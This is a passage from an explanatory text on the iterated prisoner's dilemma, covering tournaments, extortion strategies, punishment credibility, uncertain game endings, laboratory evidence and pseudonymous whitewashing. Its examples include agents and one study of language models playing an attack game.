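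Counting matches won rewards rivals, but an agent that wants as many points as possible has little reason to care about that count. The two-stage result is harder to dismiss. Its two most frequent winners did well partly because they seem to have defected in the last two rounds. This left their own scores against nice opponents at about 600, the same as for steady cooperation, but lowered most of those opponents' scores by about 5 points each. The exercise also removed the advantage tit-for-tat had gained from the kingmakers. Nice programs still won 99.7% of these tournaments, so the evidence supports cooperating first more strongly than it supports tit-for-tat in particular.

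The other programs in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat especially well. Entrants knew that it had won before, and many designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer strategies to the original 63, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them new, it didn't reach the top sixteen. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match.

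Most of the top strategies in the 272-strategy tournament had been optimised by training. They cooperated with each other but seem to have exploited weaker opponents, which tit-for-tat can't do. Their high scores don't show that they would deter defection better, because a strategy can score well in a mixed field by recognising programs that never retaliate and defecting against them. That skill wouldn't help in a field without such programs.

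### Extortion

A player can exploit an opponent it does not recognise. Press and Dyson discovered that a memory-one player can force a fixed relation between the average payoffs of the two players, X and Y, whatever the other player does. The argument below is for the simplest version, in which the game never ends.

Over a long game, X must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. After each outcome, X's strategy gives a probability of cooperating next, which can be compared with the probability if X simply repeated its last move. If X just cooperated (CC or CD), the difference is the strategy's probability minus 1. If X just defected (DC or DD), it is the probability itself. Averaged over all the rounds, these differences must come to zero, because the switches in the two directions cancel out. Y's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs,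 but not this average.

X can now choose its probabilities so that the change after each outcome is proportional to some combination of the payoffs in that outcome. Since the changes average zero, the combination must average zero too. If s<sub>X</sub> and s<sub>Y</sub> are the average payoffs, X enforces

α s<sub>X</sub> + β s<sub>Y</sub> + γ = 0

where X chooses the constants α, β and γ, as long as all four of its probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson named these zero-determinant strategies after a step in their original proof, in which a determinant becomes zero. The explanation in terms of switches follows a later proof, which Hilbe and colleagues extended to games that may end.

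One use is extortion. Call the amount by which a player's payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. Suppose X wants its own surplus to be three times Y's. It computes its surplus minus three times Y's for each outcome and divides by 26, a number large enough to keep the probabilities in range:

| Outcome (X, Y) | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | X's probability of cooperating next |
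|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X averages 3.73 points and Y averages 1.91, so the surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. Both earn less if Y cooperates less, so Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, even though X defects in more than a third of them. X uses punishment to get a larger share than Y.

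Another kind of zero-determinant strategy fixes Y's average payoff whatever Y does. If X cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD, Y averages exactly 2 points. X can fix Y's payoff at any value from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own. Tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, and in an endless game it makes the two players' average payoffs equal.

Extortioners do badly against each other. If X's surplus must be three times Y's and Y's must be three times X's, both must be zero, so each player averages 1 point. They end up there because an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so once two of them defect in the same round, they defect for ever.

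Extortion also depends on an opponent that adapts to the extortioner without expecting the extortioner to adapt in turn. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum, because an opponent that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate, lowering its own score too, until the extortioner demands less. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds. In an experiment described by Hilbe and colleagues, people played against computer programs, and the extortionate programs beat their human opponents in every game. But generous zero-determinant programs, which accept the larger share of any loss when cooperation fails, earned more on average, and people became more cooperative over time only when playing against them. When Knight and colleagues added a group of zero-determinant and related strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous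 one came first and tit-for-tat came fourth.

### Is the punishment worth carrying out?

An opponent that can reason about the extortioner may ask whether it would really go through with its threat, and the same question arises for every strategy that punishes. This is the test of subgame perfection, and tit-for-tat generally fails it. Suppose A and B both use it and A defects once. B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting:

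| Both players use | Moves of A and B in rounds 3 to 6, after A defects in round 3 | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC, DD, DD, DD | 8 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat or Forgiver | DC, CD, DC, CD | 10 | 10 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC | 12 | 7 |

In round four, B can follow tit-for-tat and retaliate, which earns it 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or it can ignore the defection, which returns both players to cooperation and earns B 3 in every round. A had the same two sequences to choose from before it defected. If A is patient enough to prefer 3 points in every round, an equally patient B will prefer them too, and won't retaliate. The threat of retaliation therefore deters A only if carrying it out would be a mistake for B, except at the one continuation probability where both players are exactly indifferent.

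Even that exception disappears once we consider a history that ends in mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players would then defect for ever and earn 1 point a round. Either could instead cooperate once and start alternating between 0 and 5 points, which a patient player prefers. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore never subgame-perfect if the players are patient enough for it to deter defection.

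Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because defecting is the best reply to permanent defection. But its punishment hurts the punisher as much as the defector. After a defection, both players get 1 point a round for the rest of the game, so both would gain by agreeing to start again. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such an agreement, because it requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. And if A expects B to agree, A can defect, propose a fresh start and defect again.

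In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin require that an agreement never lead the players to a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. Grim trigger violates this requirement because both players would prefer the cooperative part during the punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift also violates it, but only for one round of mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point and which both would do better to skip.

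A punishment can meet the requirement if the punisher gains from it. Suppose that after defecting, A has to cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. The moves from round three are DC, CD, CC, CC. Over these four rounds A earns 11 points, 1 less than if both had cooperated throughout. B earns 5 points instead of 3 in the punishment round, so it has no reason to agree if A asks to skip the punishment. A also has a reason to accept the loss if it is patient. Defecting in that round would earn it 1 point instead of 0, but B keeps defecting until A has cooperated, so A would only delay its return to 3 points a round.

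Game theorists call this rule contrite tit-for-tat. It is tit-for-tat except that a player doesn't retaliate against a punishment it deserved, which is enough to stop the alternating defections. No memory-one strategy can implement it. After a round in which A cooperated and B defected, A has to know whether B was punishing an earlier defection or starting a new conflict, and the last round looks the same in both cases. The agents therefore have to keep a record of who currently owes a round of cooperation and agree on its contents.

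## When the number of rounds is unknown

Punishment happens in later rounds, so it deters defection only if those rounds are likely enough to occur. The simplest model of an unknown ending uses a constant continuation probability, δ. After every round, another follows with probability δ, and otherwise the game stops. Round one is certain, round two happens with probability δ, round three with probability δ<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected length is the sum of these probabilities, 1/(1 − δ), or ten rounds at δ = 0.9. The expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so at δ = 0.9 players in round fifty still expect nine more, just as they did in round one.

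### How likely another round must be

Suppose B uses grim trigger. If A always cooperates, it expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. If A defects at once, it gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A loses as much in each later round as it gained by defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile only if A expects at least one more round on average, which requires δ to be at least 1/2. Waiting before defecting doesn't help A, because it faces the same choice in every round. No other strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation at a lower δ, because no punishment can hold A below 1 point a round. Players can still take turns defecting if δ is at least 1/4. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up 1 point now for a chance of 5 in the next round.

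A partner can exploit tit-for-tat's forgiveness. Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the partner's last move, A needs to compare just three plans: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation. The table gives A's expected total for each.

| A's plan against tit-for-tat | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
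| Always defect | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 26.3 |

Always defecting stops paying at δ = 1/2, as it does against grim trigger. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, so in each pair of rounds A gains 2 points and then, if the game continues, loses 3. That is unprofitable only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it meets both conditions, but even then it is not subgame-perfect. With these payoffs, the second condition is stricter.

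### How long a punishment must last

Between these two rules lies a punishment of fixed length, in which both players defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. The defector gains T − R once and loses R − P in each punishment round that actually takes place. The threat therefore works if

(R − P)(δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + … + δ<sup>k</sup>) ≥ T − R.

At δ = 0.9, the defector loses an expected 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points from one round of punishment, less than the 2 points it gained. A second round adds 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, which brings the loss to 3.42, so two rounds are enough. At δ = 0.6, the defector loses only 1.92 points over two rounds, so the punishment has to last three. The required length grows without limit as δ falls towards 1/2, where only permanent punishment is enough.

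One round of mutual defection is never enough punishment with these payoffs, because it takes away exactly what the defector gained, and the game may end before it happens. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore fails to deter defection in such a game. Under contrite tit-for-tat, the defector loses 3 points in the single punishment round instead of 2, which is enough if δ is at least 2/3.

A fixed-length punishment is as credible as the permanent punishment in grim trigger, because neither player can shorten it by cooperating. But both players have to count the rounds the same way, or one will return to cooperation while the other is still punishing.

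### When the length has an upper limit

Not knowing which round is last is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a computer draws the length of a game from 7 to 15 rounds, each equally likely, and both players know this. If they reach round 15, they know it is the last, and both defect. In round 14 there is an even chance of another round, but both will defect in that round whatever they do now, so they defect in round 14 too. The same reasoning applies to round 13, and so on back to round one.

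The threshold of 1/2 doesn't apply to this game, even though there is still an eight-in-nine chance of another round after round seven. It is valid only if the later rounds would be cooperative as long as nobody defected. The expected length is 11 rounds, the same as with a constant δ of 10/11, at which grim trigger easily sustains cooperation. But with a constant δ another round is always possible, so a defector could always lose something later, whereas the upper limit in this game creates a last possible round in which defection can't be punished.

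When the continuation probability falls over time, cooperation may or may not survive. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.8 and stays there, the players always expect at least four more rounds, and grim trigger still works. If it instead starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth after every round, no round is certain to be the last, but by round 16 the chance of another is below 0.19 and still falling. A player who cooperates earns at least 1 point less in that round than by defecting, and each later round can give the player at most 4 points above the minimum of 1. From round 16 on, the expected gain from later rounds is less than 1 point even if the partner is as generous as possible. Both players therefore defect from then on, and cooperation unravels from round 16 as it did from round 15 in the other game.

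This last result depends on players having only two actions. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, cites work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games where players can choose how much to cooperate. In these games, some cooperation can survive even as the chance of continuing falls to zero, provided the chance doesn't fall too quickly.

Unravelling also requires the players to share their knowledge of the limit. In Salmi's model, each of two partners privately knows the round in which it must leave, and the game ends when the first one leaves. If the two exit dates are independent, a partner with two rounds left expects the other to stay longer and to cooperate in the next round. It therefore cooperates now to keep that cooperation, and defects only in its own last round. If the dates are likely to coincide, each partner suspects that the other is about to defect too, and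 this simple arrangement can break down. For example, when cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 3, the arrangement fails if the probability of a common exit date is 1/2 or more. Salmi proves that a more complicated equilibrium, in which the players begin to defect at random as their exit dates approach, still gives nearly full cooperation in long games unless the exit dates are perfectly correlated.

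Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, found that cooperation is possible even when the players almost always know the exact number of rounds and are never wrong by more than a fixed amount. This is because the number is not common knowledge, so at some level of "I know that you know", the players are no longer certain. In an experiment reported in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), there were two signals about the number of rounds, one correct and one five too low, and each player received one of them. Mutual cooperation until the second-last round is then an equilibrium outcome, but so is mutual defection.

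Every real interaction has an upper limit, which might seem enough to make cooperation unravel even when the number of rounds is unknown. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) argue in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that unravelling requires a moment at which the players consider one more round impossible. Someone who is sure today that an experiment will be over in a year would hardly be sure it was about to end if it were still running in the last second of that year. They also note that cooperation falls sharply near the end of games with a known length, but shows no similar collapse in experiments with random endings. Their argument is convincing when the limit is vague and distant, but it wouldn't apply to two agents whose operator has told both of them that they will play at most 15 rounds.

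### Uncertainty about the partner's patience

The thresholds assume that each player knows the other's δ. In practice, a player may act on a lower δ because it values later points less than present ones or privately expects to leave soon. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, analyse grim trigger when each player knows only its own δ. A player whose δ is below the threshold always defects, while one above it has to consider how likely its partner is to cooperate.

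Let p be the probability that the partner uses grim trigger and not unconditional defection. If the partner uses grim trigger, A earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) points more by also using it than by always defecting. If the partner always defects, A loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 1/2, A should cooperate only if it is certain that its partner will too. A 50% chance is enough at δ = 0.6, 20% at 0.75, and about 6% at 0.9. A player should be more willing to risk being exploited once when it stands to gain more from a long cooperative relationship.

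For cooperation, both players must be patient, and A must also think it likely that B is patient, that B thinks the same of A, and so on. Such beliefs can support more than one equilibrium. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, where T is 4 instead of 5 and the threshold is therefore 1/3, each player's δ is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A player with δ = 1/2 needs at least an even chance of a cooperative partner to make cooperating worthwhile. That chance is two in three if other players with δ = 1/2 cooperate, so it should cooperate too, but only one in three if they defect, in which case it should defect.

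Even a little uncertainty about the other player's δ can raise the threshold for cooperation considerably. Suppose each player knows only that the other's δ is within a small margin of its own. With T = 4, a player with δ just above 1/3 cooperates only if it is almost certain that its partner will too. But there is nearly an even chance that the partner's δ is below 1/3, so the player defects. Slightly more patient players now face nearly an even chance of meeting one of these new defectors, so they defect too. This continues up to δ = 1/2, where an even chance that the partner cooperates is enough to justify cooperating. With T = 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for the same reason.

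A patient player can sometimes get around the problem by revealing its patience. Maor and Solan describe a player A with δ = 1/2 who thinks that B probably has a δ of only 1/4. A defects in round one. If B is as patient as A, it cooperates in that round anyway, and both use grim trigger from round two. Cooperating first loses B points in round one but raises its expected total from 2 points to 3. An impatient B wouldn't imitate this, because it would earn at most 1.08 points by cooperating first and then exploiting A, compared with 1.33 from defecting in every round.

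### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments have tested both the threshold and the difference between random and fixed endings. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money over a computer network. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with δ set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the expected lengths for those values of δ. No two students met in more than one game. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each of the first four rounds. It excludes the first three games under each condition, when players were still learning.

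| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round (random-ending sessions) | 9 | | | |
| Single round (fixed-ending sessions) | 10 | | | |
| Random, two rounds expected | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| Random, four rounds expected | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Fixed, four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

Players cooperated more in the first round when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same. By round four of the fixed games, cooperation had fallen to the level seen in one-round games. Overestimating the length of random games doesn't explain the difference, because in a separate test 93% of people who estimated that length gave the correct number or a lower one.

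Dal Bó also used two payoff tables with grim-trigger thresholds on either side of 1/2. Both had T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, which gives a threshold of 0.54, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45, which gives 0.45. When δ was 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and 19% under the second. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but even under the second table, where cooperation was an equilibrium, both players defected in more than half of all rounds.

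Dal Bó and Fréchette investigated this gap by pooling data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. About two thirds of the choices came from their own experiments, but they report that the main results hold without that data. By the seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when δ was below the grim-trigger threshold, and 49% when it was above. By the fifteenth, the figures were 17% and 53%. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people will not necessarily cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

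Much of the remaining variation comes from the risk of cooperating with a defector, which the threshold leaves out because it doesn't depend on S. In one experiment, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs, rescaled for comparison, were 5, 3, 1 and −15. The threshold is still 1/2, but a player must be 80% sure that its partner uses grim trigger before cooperating is the better choice. Very few people cooperated. In another experiment, δ was 0.875 and the rescaled payoffs were 3.67, 3, 1 and 0.33. There a player needs to be only 5% sure, and 86% of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh game.

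These percentages are the same belief cut-off as in Maor and Solan's analysis, except that the doubt here is about the partner's strategy, not its patience. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when the cut-off is 50% or less. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a δ of at least 0.6. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single encounters. Where it was risk-dominant, 56% cooperated by the seventh game and 63% by the fifteenth. People cooperated at high rates only when the cut-off was far below 50%.

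People also needed experience before the continuation probability, δ, had much effect on their choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels in treatments where it could not be an equilibrium.

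Not every study finds that random endings increase cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a study by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which groups contributed no more to a common fund under a random ending than under a fixed one. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies people use resemble those in the theory. Most are always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat, so many people who cooperate are also prepared to punish.

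People's expectations of a partner depend partly on their previous partners. In the pooled data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their previous partner had done so in the last game, though they were usually now playing with someone new. When players' initial beliefs are close to the cut-off, a few early games can therefore lead one group to settle into cooperation and an otherwise similar group to settle into defection.

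## Last rounds, single encounters and new identities

A random ending can sustain cooperation, but a known last round can undo it all the way back to round one.

### Backward induction in three rounds

Suppose A and B play exactly three rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Backward induction starts from the end:

1. In round three, nothing follows, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever happened before.
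2. In round two, both players expect mutual defection in round three whatever they do now. Only the points from round two are at stake, so both defect.
3. In round one, both expect mutual defection in rounds two and three whatever they do now, so they defect here as well.

Each player ends with 3 points instead of the 9 it would get from steady cooperation.

The argument depends on what the players know about each other. In round three, A only has to be rational, meaning that it chooses whatever earns it the most points. In round two, A must also know that B is rational, or it couldn't be sure that B will defect in round three. In round one, A must know that B knows that A is rational, since otherwise B might cooperate in round two in the hope of a reward. Each extra round adds a level of knowledge, so a game of 100 rounds needs 99 levels. Common knowledge of rationality includes all of them.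 A must also keep believing that B will act rationally in rounds two and three even if B cooperates in round one, which the argument rules out.

Four other assumptions are easier to miss. The number of rounds and the payoffs must be common knowledge too. Each player must be able to carry out any strategy, however complicated. Players must not be able to respond to each other within a round. And the last round must have only one equilibrium outcome, so that nothing the players do earlier can change it.

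Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that in any Nash equilibrium, subgame perfect or not, both players defect in every round they actually play. If they didn't, there would be a last round in which somebody cooperated, and that player could defect there without losing anything later, because both players defect from then on anyway.

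### Doubt about the partner

Cooperation can return if A is unsure what kind of player B is. Suppose the game has two rounds, and B plays tit-for-tat with probability π and otherwise always defects.

| A's plan | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against a constant defector | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7π |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4π |

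Cooperating first is better if π is greater than 1/3. A's two remaining plans, which both cooperate in round two, are never best.

Adding a third round raises the cut-off to 1/2, because tit-for-tat's forgiveness weakens A's reason to cooperate at the start. A learns B's type from B's first move, even if A defects in round one. If B plays tit-for-tat, A can then cooperate in round two to win it back and defect in round three, for 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 points. That is only 1 point less than A would get by cooperating first. Against a constant defector, A gains 1 point by defecting first.

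Kreps and colleagues replace the constant defector with a rational player. In their model, player A thinks there is a small chance that player B can play only tit-for-tat. Once B deviates from tit-for-tat, it is common knowledge that B is rational, and by backward induction both players defect for the rest of the game. A rational B therefore imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, and A does well by cooperating with B.

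Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula implies that a rational B will certainly imitate tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, where q is the probability A currently assigns to B being a tit-for-tat player. If q is 10%, that is 62 rounds, which guarantees imitation for most of a game of 1,000 rounds but none in a game of ten. The limits are loose, though, and the paper gives an example in which players should defect only in the last round.

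A may even know for certain that B is not a tit-for-tat player. As long as B isn't sure that A knows this, B will keep imitating one in the hope of deceiving A, and A will act as if it were deceived because it does better that way.

The result depends on the kind of doubt. A small chance that a partner is committed to reciprocity does more for cooperation than a small chance that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other has this preference, cooperating until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is defecting throughout. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium.

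### Strategies that cannot count

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that cooperation can arise even when players have no doubt about their partner. He kept the players fully rational but limited the complexity of their strategies. He measured a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states in the smallest machine that can carry it out, a measure he also uses in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*.

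Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, but a strategy that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth needs 100. While its partner cooperates, the machine receives the same input every round, so returning to an earlier state would trap it in a loop before it reached the defection. If both players are limited to 99 states and use grim trigger, neither gains by switching strategies. The latest either could first defect is round 99, which would gain it 2 points and then lose it 2 in round 100. Cooperation for all 100 rounds is therefore an equilibrium.

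The limit on states can be much higher than this. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, long games still have cooperative equilibria when the machines have more states than there are rounds, provided that the limit for at least one machine grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. But in the simple version of the argument, counting rounds uses up some of a machine's states. An agent doesn't have to count if its prompt gives the current round and the total number of rounds.

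Leaving out strategies that defect near the end can also make cooperation look more stable than it is. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argues that Axelrod's evolutionary simulation favoured cooperation because its restricted set of strategies had no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's simulations that kept that equilibrium, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

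### A better and a worse ending

The last round can also serve as a reward if it has more than one equilibrium. Suppose A and B can choose a third action, disconnecting. If either player disconnects, both get −2 points in that round. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of a single round, and so is mutual disconnection, because a player whose partner disconnects gets −2 whatever it does.

In a two-round game, both players can now plan to cooperate in round one and defect in round two, but to disconnect in round two if either defects in round one. A player that defects in round one gets 5 − 2 = 3 points, while one that keeps to the plan gets 3 + 1 = 4. The threat to disconnect is credible because mutual defection and mutual disconnection are both equilibria of the last round. With more rounds, the players can cooperate in all but the last.

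Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a general version in *Finitely Repeated Games*. If a game meets certain weak conditions and is repeated enough times, there are subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any combination the game allows that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet these conditions because it has only one equilibrium.

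Like grim trigger, such threats may fail if the players can renegotiate, as Benoit and Krishna point out in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993). After a defection in the example, both players would prefer mutual defection to disconnecting.

### How people play a known ending

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner as they gain experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five of them and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly drawn partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. On the scale used here, with 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the payoffs were T = 5 and S = −1.8 in the easy version, and T = 9 and S = −4.7 in the difficult version.

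The cut-off is again how sure a player must be, for cooperating to be worthwhile, that its partner uses grim trigger. The other columns give the percentage who cooperated.

| Version | Cut-off | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49 | 57 | 4 |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49 | 45 | 4 |
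| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80 | 88 | 3 |

The two middle rows test the common explanation that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that gave both games the same cut-off, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly even though one game was twice as long. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making cooperation more valuable.

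With experience, most people settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round or until somebody defected, and then defecting for the rest of the game. In the easy eight-round version, 57% of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 89% in the last. The best reply to a partner who plans to stop cooperating in round seven is to stop in round six, so players should learn to defect earlier. Among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the most common round of first defection did move earlier, but only by about one round for every ten games.

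The average round of first defection did not show this change. It stayed at 5.3 in the easy eight-round version because fewer people defected at the very start, which offset the fact that those who cooperated stopped sooner. Earlier experiments covered different stages of these two trends, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, while cooperation in round five had dropped to 9%. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. The simulations do not show whether cooperation would eventually vanish in the easy version too.

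It is less clear whether doubt about the partner's type explains this behaviour. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative participants from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. People also revised their beliefs a good deal from one game to the next, which the 1982 model doesn't cover.

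The speed of response also matters, because a known ending does little damage when a defector gains almost nothing before its partner can respond. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had people play for exactly 60 seconds, earning points continuously and free to change their action at any time. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. Dividing the minute into eight periods cut the rate by more than half, but with one-second periods it came close to the continuous level again. A defector can exploit its partner for 7.5 seconds before the partner can respond in the eight-period game, but for only one second in the faster game.

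### When only the relationship ends

A round can be the last one between two agents even though both carry on afterwards. One cause is a defection that ends the relationship. Suppose B stops dealing with A after A's first defection, and A then earns v points a round elsewhere. Cooperating is worthwhile for A if

δ ≥ 2/(5 − v).

Breaking off contact is a severe punishment only for an agent with poor alternatives. If A has nowhere else to go and v is 0, a continuation probability of 0.4 is enough to deter defection, which is lower than the 0.5 that grim trigger requires. If v is 2, the probability must be at least 2/3. If A can immediately find a new partner that cooperates, v is 3, and deterrence fails if there is any chance that the interaction will end.

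The temptation to defect can also be too large for any response to deter. At δ = 0.9, cooperation worth 3 points a round has an expected total of 30 points. An agent that can take more than 30 points at once, for instance because it controls its partner's account, gains by doing so even if it never earns anything again. The partner has to prevent this by limiting how much it exposes in a single round.

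Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models play a game of this kind. Two agents chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, 51 of them in round one. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked under this condition. With a known length of ten rounds, all 80 games ended in an attack. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned the danger of being attacked first. The attacks don't show that the models reasoned badly, because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them points. Neither the models nor a reader could calculate whether attacking first was worth more than the future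 rounds it would end.

An agent's missing memory has a similar effect, but only on its partner's incentives. Suppose A and B meet every week for ten rounds, and B starts each session with an empty record. A can defect in round ten without being punished, because B won't know about it next week. If A keeps records, B still has a reason to cooperate, since A can punish it in the next session. B could protect itself by storing a single mark next to A's name, which is enough to carry a punishment into the next session, but it would have to recognise A when they met again.

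### Cheap pseudonyms

An agent that can return under a new name escapes any punishment attached to the old one. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when participants can change names freely.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

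If names are permanent, strangers can sustain cooperation almost as well as fixed partners. Everyone cooperates, but players defect against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. A defector gains 1 point and then loses 2 if it is still in the game, so the threat deters defection if α, the chance of leaving before the next round, is at most 1/2. The chance of staying, 1 − α, serves as the continuation probability.

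If new names are free, a defector can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. A newcomer's first encounter must therefore be bad enough to deter players from defecting and changing names. In Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" equilibrium, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. A player that defects and changes its name gains 1 point. In the next round, if it is still there, it risks losing 2 points if it meets an established player, or 1 point if it meets a newcomer, whom it can no longer exploit. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds for the expected loss to equal the gain.

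The loss over a lifetime is modest, about half a point out of an expected 10, but most of those who bear it have done nothing wrong. In the paper's examples, an eBay seller may wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people who trade game cards online expect the person without a reputation to send first.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population with occasional errors if α is below 0.3. Established players must on average earn more than newcomers, or they would defect and start again under a new identity. Letting them exploit newcomers creates this difference with the smallest total loss, because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses. If newcomers instead had to begin by cooperating less with everyone, both sides would lose.

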